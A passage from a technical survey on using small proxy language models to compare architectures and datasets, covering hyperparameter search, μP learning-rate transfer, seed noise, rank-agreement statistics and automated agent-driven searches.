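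A researcher who wants to predict perplexity or retrieval should therefore keep a recall task in the suite and make it hard enough that known good and bad designs get different scores. Depo and Brevo are worth adding when the target will need several steps of internal reasoning, as long as the researcher treats their rankings as untested predictions.

### TinyStories and SimpleStories

A model trained on a generated skill such as Depo can't write a sentence, so it can't be used to study how grammar or a coherent plot develops. Small models trained on ordinary text aren't much better for this purpose. Eldan and Li (2023) note in *TinyStories* that models with around 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words even after extensive training.

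Eldan and Li kept the language natural but reduced what it covers. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical 3- or 4-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a few randomly chosen words. Models trained on these stories learned to write several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar, even with fewer than 10 million parameters or only one transformer block. The breadth of ordinary training text, and not only model size, had therefore kept small models from writing fluent English.

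A story has no single correct continuation, so Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the models' writing as a teacher would grade a student's. Scores for grammar leveled off at smaller model sizes than scores for consistency with the story's beginning. The separate scores let a researcher measure skills that an average loss combines. But GPT-4 also helped write the training stories, so it may favor models that imitate its style.

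In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) gave researchers more control over the content by using prompts with adjustable settings at several levels. These settings make the stories more varied in wording and meaning. The dataset contains 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on the language. In their tests, models trained on SimpleStories learned more from the same number of examples than models trained on TinyStories, and their internal workings were easier to interpret.

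Neither improvement shows that designs that work on stories will also work on web text, and direct tests of this are hard to find. Two results already described offer partial evidence. The theory of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues held on both TinyStories and Wikipedia articles, although the exponents differed. Canon layers lowered loss on TinyStories at 4 million parameters, and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.60 to 9.19 at 8 billion. The Canon result covers only one design, and the larger model used a different mix of position encoding.

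Forgather's experiment, which compared ten models with different combinations of Canon layers and position encoding, would be a good starting point for a proper test. Training the same ten designs on web text, with several seeds each, would show how often the design that does better on the stories also does better on web text. Even close agreement would apply only to what the stories contain. They involve few facts beyond a small child's experience, so training on them can't show which architecture stores more knowledge.

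## Tuning the small models and measuring noise

The Forgather experiment used a single learning rate for all ten of its designs, so part of the difference between them may come from how well that rate suited each one. Suppose design A reaches a loss of 3.10 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 3.00 at 0.003, while design B reaches 3.05 and 3.04. A researcher who tries only 0.001 will prefer B, although A is better when each design uses its best rate.

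Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which makes the problem worse. Tuning every candidate properly takes many runs, but each run takes little compute at this size.

### Recurrent models that fail at the wrong learning rate

Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the multi-query recall comparison from *Zoology* with a finer grid of learning rates and three random seeds per setting. Their whole study took more than 3,000 runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours. Two-layer attention models solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates but reached almost perfect accuracy within a narrow range, which a coarse grid can miss.

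With the finer grid of learning rates, Mamba solved recall on sequences much longer than its width, so it had seemed to need extra width largely because of which learning rates were tried. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and modern recurrent models differ mainly in how easily they learn, and less in what they can represent. This conclusion fits Mamba better than Hyena, which still lagged after tuning.

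A narrow window is still a disadvantage, because a developer who can train the target only once may miss it. But being unable to do recall is a different problem and needs a different fix.

The number of layers can also change which architecture performs best. With one layer instead of two, a well-tuned Mamba still solved recall, while attention failed at every width tested. Adding a simple convolution let the one-layer attention model solve it too, which agrees with Allen-Zhu's account of why Canon layers help.

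### How many settings to try

Lourie and colleagues measured how much hyperparameter search a small language model needs. For each run, they drew seven settings at random: the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warmup length, two AdamW constants and one position-encoding constant. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. They then fitted a scaling law to the best runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million.

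With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other refinements had less effect on whether a law appeared. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut the squared prediction error at the largest size by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it. Different ways of counting parameters made little difference.

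The reason small searches fail is that good configurations are rare in small models. The team measured loss in *bits per character*, which uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the number of characters, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of four random configurations is that good is therefore

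$$1 - (1 - 0.079)^4 = 28\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.281)^4 = 73\%$$

at the two sizes. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach the same 73%. And 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. If a token averages four or five characters, it is about 0.3 in the per-token loss, far more than most differences between designs.

Sensitivity falls partly because fewer settings matter in larger models. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, but only in a few directions. Lourie and colleagues call the number of such directions, γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, and found that it drops to about one as models grow. If *M* random points fill a space of γ dimensions, the nearest one to the optimum is at a distance of about $M^{-1/\gamma}$. Squaring this gives the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible:

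$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}$$

By their calculation, a gap that takes 100 runs to reach when γ is 2 takes 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3. These counts exclude seed noise and runs outside the region where the quadratic shape holds. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of fully trained configurations fall in that region, so getting 100 runs inside it would take about 1,250 random runs.

Searches like this are practical because 256 runs at 4 million parameters together use only a quarter as much compute as one run at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model sizes for extrapolation. In their example, the smallest models get the most runs but the largest get most of the compute, because an error at the largest sizes distorts the extrapolation most. They have not yet tried this plan.

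### Where to put the normalization layers

The pre-norm and post-norm comparison from the first section shows what such a search can settle. If *x* is the signal passing through a transformer and *f* is an attention or other sublayer, the two designs compute

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{norm}(x + f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + f(\text{norm}(x))$$

The original transformer used post-norm and needed careful tuning. Researchers proposed pre-norm for language models in 2018, but a 2019 study found post-norm better for translation when data was plentiful. A theoretical analysis of gradients at the start of training settled the question in 2020.

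Lourie and colleagues trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-norm they trained 511, 512 and 128, because it proved harder to tune. Besides the seven settings above, they varied the number of layers and attention heads. Before comparing the designs, they made four checks:

| Check | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Do the best scores follow the pattern expected near an optimum? | Yes, readily | Yes, but only among a smaller share of the runs |
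| Does tuning get easier as the model grows? | Clearly | Only slightly, with many runs still stuck at a worse loss |
| Do models with equal loss have equal abilities? | Yes | Yes, on the same trend as pre-norm |
| Does a law fitted at 4 and 34 million parameters predict the loss at 134 million? | Very well | Reasonably well |

In the first check, the best 50% of fully trained pre-norm runs at 134 million parameters followed the expected pattern, but only the best 10% of post-norm runs did. The difficulty of tuning post-norm is therefore a separate finding, which a comparison at a single learning rate would have confused with the quality of the design.

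Pre-norm had the better scaling law over the sizes tested. In extrapolations to larger sizes, it stayed ahead only when both designs were fitted with the same irreducible error. When each had its own, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, contrary to current practice. The fourth check could not help choose between the fits, because both predicted the held-out size about equally well.

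The crossing is weak evidence, because a comparison so far outside the data depends mostly on two unreliable estimates of the irreducible error *E*. A good argument for using the same *E* for both designs is that they predict the same text, and a perfect predictor would have the same loss with either design. A researcher in 2018 could have made this argument without knowing the answer. But a real architecture may level off above that loss, so the safer conclusion is the one from the range tested.

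At the two smaller sizes, post-norm lost despite getting four times as many tuning runs as pre-norm, so the unequal search doesn't weaken that result. At 134 million parameters, each design got 128 runs. Post-norm probably needed more, so pre-norm's lead there may be partly due to tuning.

### Why comparing datasets calls for different settings

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to comparisons between models trained on the same data. For comparisons between datasets, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal, which looks like the opposite of careful tuning.

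At companies, a data team usually compares candidate datasets by training a small model on each with identical settings, and a training team then tunes the large model for the chosen dataset. The data team should therefore look for the dataset that does best when the settings are tuned for it, which a comparison with identical settings doesn't measure. In one test, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the web dataset DCLM than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. At a slightly higher learning rate the order reversed, both in loss and in average accuracy on five benchmarks. Each result came from three seeds, and both learning rates were near the best.

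The main experiment used 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates. Three proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters each ranked the datasets, and these rankings were compared with those of a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. When the proxies were trained at standard learning rates, the *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.75. At very small rates it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. Selecting only the top few datasets with a standard-rate proxy could raise the larger model's validation loss by more than 0.25.

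Their explanation considers a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data and *H* the curvature of the validation loss. A step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, (g_{\text{val}} \cdot g) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term measures how far training on the dataset pushes the model in the direction that lowers validation loss. The second is a penalty for overshooting. Suppose $g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and $g^{\top} H g$ is 12 for A and 4 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.04 and B by 0.07. At a very small learning rate, the penalty is negligible, so the ranking depends on the first term alone. Wang and colleagues found that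 ranking datasets by this term gives similar results in small and large models. They also proved a version of the result for wide random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network.

The suggested learning rates for language models are about 0.00001 to 0.000001. The evidence covers target models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each text once. The choice of validation text matters a lot, because at such low rates a dataset's score mostly reflects how closely it resembles that text. A dataset whose benefits appear only late in training could rank too low.

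Both groups want to compare candidates at their best, but the shortcut of using low learning rates probably works only for comparing datasets. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on every dataset and did not use low rates to compare architectures. Architectures differ in how well they train at useful rates; post-norm and Mamba are examples. At a low rate, a model's weights barely change, so it won't have learned recall or any other skill that separates architectures. There is no obvious substitute for tuning each architecture.

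### Carrying the learning rate to the target

After using the proxy to choose the best candidate, researchers still have to set the target's learning rate, and the small model's best value is usually wrong for a wider model. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate for a fully connected network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. The paper's solution is the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best base rate stays about the same.

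The main rule follows from how a hidden unit works. The unit adds up *n* weighted inputs, where *n* is the width of the layer before it. The Adam algorithm changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. Because the changes tend to line up with the inputs, their effects add instead of canceling, so one step can shift the unit's sum by about η*n*. With inputs of size 1 and a rate of 0.001, the shift is 0.256 at width 256 but 4.1 at width 4,096. To keep it constant, the rate has to fall in proportion to width:

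$$\eta_{\text{target}} = \eta_{\text{proxy}} \times \frac{n_{\text{proxy}}}{n_{\text{target}}}$$

If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, the hidden layers of a model with width 4,096 should use 0.004 / 16 = 0.00025. The embedding table keeps its original learning rate because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the model's width. The output layer needs smaller initial weights, and attention logits should be divided by the head dimension $d_h$ instead of its square root.

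Yang and colleagues used these rules to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by searching for settings on a 40-million-parameter proxy. The search took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model, which reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. Better tuning may not explain the whole gain, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the tuned model used more precise arithmetic after training kept diverging without it.

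### Limits of the width rule

The smallest proxies may be too small for μP. Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transfer if the proxy meets certain minimums, including a width of 256, 4 layers and 5,000 training steps. Lourie and colleagues' standard 4-million-parameter model has a width of 64 and 2 layers. A researcher could compare designs with a model that small, then tune a somewhat larger one to find the target's learning rate.

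Weight decay needs its own adjustment. Yang and colleagues did not expect it to transfer, and Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that it is mainly responsible for learning rate transfer in long runs. The width rule relies on updates lining up with the inputs much better than the existing weights do, which was true only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow models needed updates of the same size relative to their weights.

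In the usual version of AdamW, the long-run relative size of an update is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay. Dividing η by 16 while leaving λ alone therefore makes the relative updates 4 times too small. Multiplying λ by 16 corrects this. If the small model uses η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the large model uses η = 0.00025 and λ = 1.6, which keeps the product at 0.0004. With this change, learning rates transferred well in language models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Kosson and colleagues conclude that the width rule then mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could sometimes replace it with a longer, exponential warmup.

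Transfer across depth is less certain. *Tensor Programs V* reported it for pre-norm transformers but not post-norm ones, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about it. Most tests also use pure transformers. These tests extend to models with about 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

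A newer comparison found that another method works better at large scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tuned mixture-of-experts models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best rate:

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

By this formula, a model ten times larger needs a learning rate about 40% lower, and ten times more data needs one about 55% lower. Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted rate scored clearly higher on English and Chinese exam questions than those with settings transferred by μP, even though the team had adjusted the transfer for depth, weight decay and training length. The proxy model for the transfer had 2 billion parameters, so the gap is unlikely to come from the proxy being too small. The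 result suggests that the choice of rate still matters at 12 billion parameters, although Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as models grew to 268 million.

Theory only partly justifies reusing a small model's settings in a large one. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate transfers across width, but only for linear networks trained by plain gradient descent. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, showed that tuning a small model saves compute only if the error in the transferred settings shrinks faster with model size than the loss does. They constructed synthetic problems where this holds and others where μP is no better than tuning the large model directly. Before a very expensive run, it is therefore worth testing the predicted learning rate at an intermediate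 size, along with rates two or three times higher and lower.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Give every candidate the same search space and number of runs, and decide both in advance. Yang and colleagues note that many papers keep all settings fixed when they compare a new design with older ones, which assumes that the designs share their best settings. If a candidate's best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range for all of them. If one design costs more per run, report the compute as well as the number of runs.

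2. Sample settings such as the learning rate and weight decay on a logarithmic scale, so that the search covers 0.0001 to 0.001 as thoroughly as 0.001 to 0.01.

3. Check whether the search has finished. If the second half of the runs improved the best loss by more than the gap between the candidates, the ranking could still change.

4. Retrain each candidate's best configuration with several new seeds. The winning run from the search doesn't count as one of them, because it may have won partly by luck.

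5. Report the difference between the candidates alongside the variation between seeds.

The fixed seeds in Lourie and colleagues' experiments gave their runs the same data order, which makes settings easier to compare but doesn't show how much results vary by chance. Here is the calculation for two invented designs with five seeds each:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
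|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 3.412 | 3.398 | 3.405 | 3.421 | 3.404 | 3.408 | 0.0088 |
| Design B | 3.391 | 3.402 | 3.386 | 3.396 | 3.380 | 3.391 | 0.0085 |

B's average loss is lower by 0.017. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0088^2}{5} + \frac{0.0085^2}{5}} = 0.0055$$

With five seeds per design, the 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors, or 0.013. The advantage is therefore between 0.004 and 0.030. This is good evidence that B is better at these settings, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain. A researcher who had used only the second seed would have picked A. Narrowing the margin to 0.005 would require about 24 seeds per design.

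When runs either solve a task or fail completely, as recurrent models often do on recall, it's better to report how many seeds succeeded, because an average is less informative. Even three successes out of three are weak evidence of reliability, since a design that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of that result.

Repeating the best configuration also leaves out the luck of the search that found it. Yang and colleagues measured this on a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters by repeating the whole search 25 times. With the same compute, they could try 5 configurations on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations:

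| Search | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 configurations on the full model | 33.62 | 35.00 | 35.35 | 35.45 |
| 64 configurations on the proxy, transferred with μP | 35.27 | 35.33 | 35.45 | 35.53 |

Suppose a researcher compared the full model with an identical copy, tuning each with its own search over 5 configurations. About a quarter of the time, one search would land in the bottom quarter of outcomes and the other in the top half. The two copies would then differ by at least 1.38 BLEU, and running more seeds of the chosen configurations wouldn't reveal that the gap came from the searches. Repeating a search 25 times is seldom practical, but a researcher who has tried 64 random configurations per design can randomly split each set into four groups of 16 and compare the best result from each group. This roughly shows how much a 16-run search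 depends on luck, without any more training.

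## Testing whether small-scale rankings hold at larger scale

With careful tuning and enough seeds, researchers can establish that design B beats design A at 4 million parameters, but not that B will also win at 1 billion. They have to train several candidates at both sizes and compare the rankings to find out whether the result holds.

Researchers have tested whether small-scale rankings hold at larger scale most thoroughly for the choice of a language model's training data. Small runs order about 80% of pairs of datasets correctly, and newer ways of scoring the small models reach that level with far less compute. Results for other choices are less consistent. When AI agents try hundreds of changes on a small model, some of the changes they keep only looked good by luck.

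### Four validity questions

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat research on large models as an attempt to measure a causal effect: how much would an outcome change if the developer changed one part of the training recipe? They borrow four questions from the social sciences. Here is how each applies to multi-query recall, used as a proxy for how well an architecture will do as a language model:

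- *Statistical validity*: is the measured difference reliable? Mamba solves recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a few runs could show a large gap or none.
- *Internal validity*: did the architecture cause the difference? If the learning rates tried happen to suit attention, the comparison partly measures tuning.
- *External validity*: does the effect hold for the target? At 1.4 billion parameters, missing recall explained a much smaller share of Hyena's gap to attention than in most of the smaller models.
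- *Construct validity*: do the task and its score measure what the researcher wants to know? The recall task measures what a layer can learn from dedicated practice, whereas a developer wants to know what it will learn from ordinary text.

König and colleagues consider external validity the main concern when a small language model is trained on the same kind of data as the target. A synthetic task also replaces the data and the score, which puts construct validity at risk. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where many researchers fine-tune a model on a text several times to estimate how much it would memorize in pretraining. Pretraining usually includes each text only once, so these experiments tend to overestimate memorization.

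König and colleagues also stress that small runs alone can't establish that a result transfers to larger scale. In the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers, for example, thousands more runs at 4 million parameters would have reduced the statistical error without showing which way of extrapolating the scaling laws was right. Calling the fitted curve a "scaling law" adds no evidence, because the term usually just restates the claim that the result holds across scale.

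### Setting up the test

A validation study should start from a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "Among attention-free layers with equal state size, those that recall more pairs will give a lower loss on rare repeated bigrams when used in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text." The claim "Recall predicts model quality" is too vague.

The candidates should include some designs whose ranking at the target scale is already known, and some that did badly on the proxy. The test of MAD had few of the latter. But clearly bad designs make a proxy look better than it is, because almost any test can separate broken designs from working ones. Reporting agreement among close contenders separately helps avoid this problem.

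Next, the researcher runs every candidate at several small sizes and holds out a larger one. With ten candidates, the proxy might use models of 4 million and 34 million parameters, and the held-out size might be 134 million. Training three seeds of each candidate at 134 million takes 30 runs, or about half the compute of one run at 1 billion, not counting tuning. If the ranking changes at 134 million, the researcher finds out before relying on it to choose a candidate for larger runs. If it holds, the researcher still needs a few runs at 1 billion to support a claim about that size, preferably including a candidate that the proxy ranked low.

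The larger runs are held out only if nobody used them to choose the task, its difficulty or the score. Before looking at their results, the researcher should also write down how closely the small-scale and larger-scale rankings must agree. For ten candidates, the requirement could be that at least 36 of the 45 pairs are in the right order and every known winner ranks above every known loser. The synthetic task should also predict the larger-scale ranking better than a simple alternative that uses the same compute, such as training a tiny language model with each design and ranking the designs by loss. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use it for ranking.

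### Measuring agreement

Suppose a proxy ranks five designs, and the researcher then trains all five at the target size:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank at the target | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual rank correlation, Spearman's ρ, depends on the sum of the squared differences *d*² and the number of candidates *n*:

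$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. Five designs make ten pairs, and the proxy gets two of them wrong (A and B, and D and E), so its decision accuracy is 80%. The rank correlation looks similar here, but random guessing gives a decision accuracy of 50% and a rank correlation of 0.

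This result could easily be luck. Five designs can be ordered in 120 ways, all equally likely if the proxy were worthless. Eight of these orderings have a correlation of at least 0.8, and another eight have one of −0.8 or lower, so the two-sided *p*-value is 16/120, or about 0.13. If only one pair of adjacent designs had swapped places, the *p*-value would still be 0.08. With five designs, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gets below the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten, a correlation of 0.8 has a *p*-value below 0.01.

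Even a tiny *p*-value only rules out a proxy with no predictive value. Neither measure accounts for how serious a mistake is. In the example, a developer who trusts the proxy will build A, although B is better. This hardly matters if the losses of A and B differ by 0.001, but a difference of 0.1 would be serious. A validation study should therefore also report how much worse the proxy's top choice is than the best candidate at the target scale.

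### How often small runs choose the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small-scale rankings of pretraining datasets hold at larger scale. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, which took about 820,000 GPU-hours. The datasets were well-known text collections and variants of them that differed in filtering, mixing and deduplication. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal amount. The target ranking ordered the datasets by the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds.

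Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models correctly ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each small run takes roughly 2% of the compute of a target run. The small models were trained at standard learning rates, and the much lower rates that Wang and colleagues recommend for comparing datasets might rank them more accurately.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, and none beat ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a single-size ranking can't show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The team often saw the trends cross, though real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Fitting the curves probably added about as much error as it removed.

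The benchmarks in this average also differed widely in how predictable they were. Researchers could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 1/100,000 of the compute used at the target size. On BoolQ, predictions were little better than guessing unless they came from partly trained models of the target size.

### Why accuracy is a poor score for small models

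Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 10% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 30% to the most likely wrong answer. Training on a better dataset raises the right answer's probability to 20%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. A score based on probabilities can show this progress long before the model starts answering correctly.

What matters for ranking is how far apart the datasets are compared with the noise. If two datasets truly differ by δ, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, one run of each gives the right order with probability

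$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ equals σ, this is 76%. If δ is twice σ, it is 92%. A better score can therefore spread the datasets further apart or vary less between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer did one or the other on many benchmarks.

With this score, small models predicted the target ranking on two programming benchmarks about 80% of the time, whereas their accuracy had been almost useless for predicting it. Five benchmarks or benchmark families, including these two, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks did not improve.

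The advantage disappears as the proxy approaches the target's size, where accuracy tends to predict better. Construct validity is also in question, because the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the subject the model has seen. The total can be a good way to rank datasets, but it is weak evidence of a model's ability to answer questions.

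### Scoring small models on written solutions

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, extended the idea with a method called rBridge. A strong language model first writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question. The small model processes this solution instead of having to produce its own, and the researchers measure its loss on each token. They weight each loss according to the strong model's confidence in that token, so that a crucial step in a calculation counts for more than an arbitrary formatting choice.

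The written reasoning helps because it resembles ordinary pretraining text. Benchmark answers are often terse, and an earlier method's solutions contained phrases like "Final Answer:", which are rare in pretraining text, so a small model's loss on them is a noisy measure. Accuracy can be a worse one. As Koh and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on more data, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, drifted downward, while larger models steadily improved.

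In a test on DataDecide's 25 datasets, with proxies of 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters and a target model of 1.2 billion, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The five baselines were accuracy and four scores based on answer probabilities, and the best of them needed at least 100 times more compute to rank the datasets equally well. In the setting that used the least compute, a 3.7-million-parameter model trained on 87.3 million tokens, ranking by accuracy was no better than chance.

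The 80.8% is an average over only two fairly easy benchmarks, because harder ones such as MATH500 were too noisy at this scale. For harder benchmarks, the team used a 1-billion-parameter proxy to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a new dataset. For each of the five benchmarks tested, they correctly predicted whether the new dataset would beat an existing one. It did so only on MATH500. But the test compared only one pair of datasets, so it shows little about how often the method would choose correctly.

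*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for the strong model's probabilities, which companies often don't publish. Its best score for ranking datasets measures how often the next token of the written solution is among the small model's top five guesses, with more weight on common tokens. On DataDecide's ten benchmarks, this score's decision accuracy exceeded 85% with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to match that, and rBridge did worse than the new score at almost every amount of compute.

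However, Patel and colleagues chose this score from a library of 80 after seeing the results, so 85% is probably optimistic. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models from six families on six hard benchmarks, gives an idea of how much such a choice can inflate agreement. When they chose the best single score using all the results, its average rank correlation was 0.62. When they chose using other benchmarks and only some of the models, it fell to 0.54. rBridge reached only 0.33 on this task, so a score that ranks datasets well may not rank unrelated models well.

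All three studies used the same 25 datasets. As researchers develop more methods on these datasets, a high score on them becomes weaker evidence of performance on new data. Researchers should also test the next method on datasets that played no part in its development.

### Rankings of recommendation models

Recommendation models predict, for example, whether a user will click on a post. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested proxies for two such models at Meta. Each candidate was a single change to the architecture, the input features or the training data. The team first trained the unchanged model repeatedly to measure the *noise floor*, the variation between identical runs. They then made smaller versions by cutting the training data and shrinking the *embedding tables*, which hold a row of numbers for each value of an input such as a user or an ad. This reduced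 compute by 88% for the first model. For the second, which is about 35 times larger, they also removed features and layers, and the total reduction was 79%. These proxies are much closer in compute to their targets than DataDecide's smallest models are to theirs.

For the first model, the rank correlation over 14 held-out changes was 0.755, or 0.80 when the team used earlier training runs to extrapolate the proxy's learning curve. Six of the changes had a full-scale effect larger than the noise floor. The proxy ranked all six correctly, which a random ordering would do with probability 1 in 720. But identifying those six changes requires the full-scale runs, so this result doesn't show how well the proxy would rank new changes. For the larger model, the correlation with extrapolation was 0.71 over seven held-out changes, which is not statistically significant with so few changes.

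The team also tested four public models on a public dataset of ad clicks, with ten held-out changes. The table shows the rank correlation between each half-size proxy and the full model, without extrapolation:

| What the team halved | DLRM | DeepFM | xDeepFM | DCN-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table rows | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Table width | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Training data | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
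| Rows and width | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Rows and data | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.75 | −0.44 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

For DeepFM, halving the rows preserved the ranking almost perfectly, but halving the width as well tended to reverse it. A proxy can therefore give the wrong ranking even when it is half the size of the target. No single way of shrinking worked best for every model, and because only ten candidates were compared, some of the differences must be noise.

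Low prediction error is not enough to ensure a correct ranking. When the team halved DCN-v2's table rows, the average error was below the noise floor, but the ranking was essentially random. Many of the changes had such similar effects that small errors could change their order.

Wesanekar and colleagues recommend choosing how to shrink a model by testing the options on past changes whose full-scale results are known. This makes old full-scale runs valuable, including those of rejected ideas. The final check still needs changes that weren't used to make that choice. Some changes also have effects that reverse with scale, which tests at a single small size can't reveal. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a change that hurt a small recommendation model but helped the full-size one.

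### The best of many worthless changes

Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect, with one run each. The results will still vary, and the best will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. With 100 changes, the best will look about 2.5 standard deviations better, and with 700, about 3.1. In the invented example of two designs with five seeds each, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.009, so the best of 20 such changes would seem to lower the loss by 0.016, almost as much as the real difference of 0.017 between the designs.

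An automated search that keeps every apparent improvement can collect several such changes. Suppose it compares each new run with the lowest loss so far and never repeats a run. If no change has any effect, the *i*-th one sets a new record with probability 1/(*i*+1), because the *i*+1 runs, including the original one, are equally likely to be the best. After 700 changes, the expected number kept is

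$$\sum_{i=1}^{700} \frac{1}{i+1} \approx 6.1$$

So the search would report about six improvements, and its best loss would keep falling, although it had discovered nothing.

### Do AI agents' discoveries hold on larger models?

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent does this kind of search. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for about five minutes and measures the loss on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the loss improves and otherwise undoes it.

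Karpathy let an agent tune a 12-layer model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster. On a public leaderboard, the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

This is good evidence that the 20 changes transferred as a package, because luck on the small model wouldn't speed up the larger one. It doesn't show that every change helped, since a few strong ones could have made up for others that did nothing or did harm. Finding out which ones helped would require removing them one at a time.

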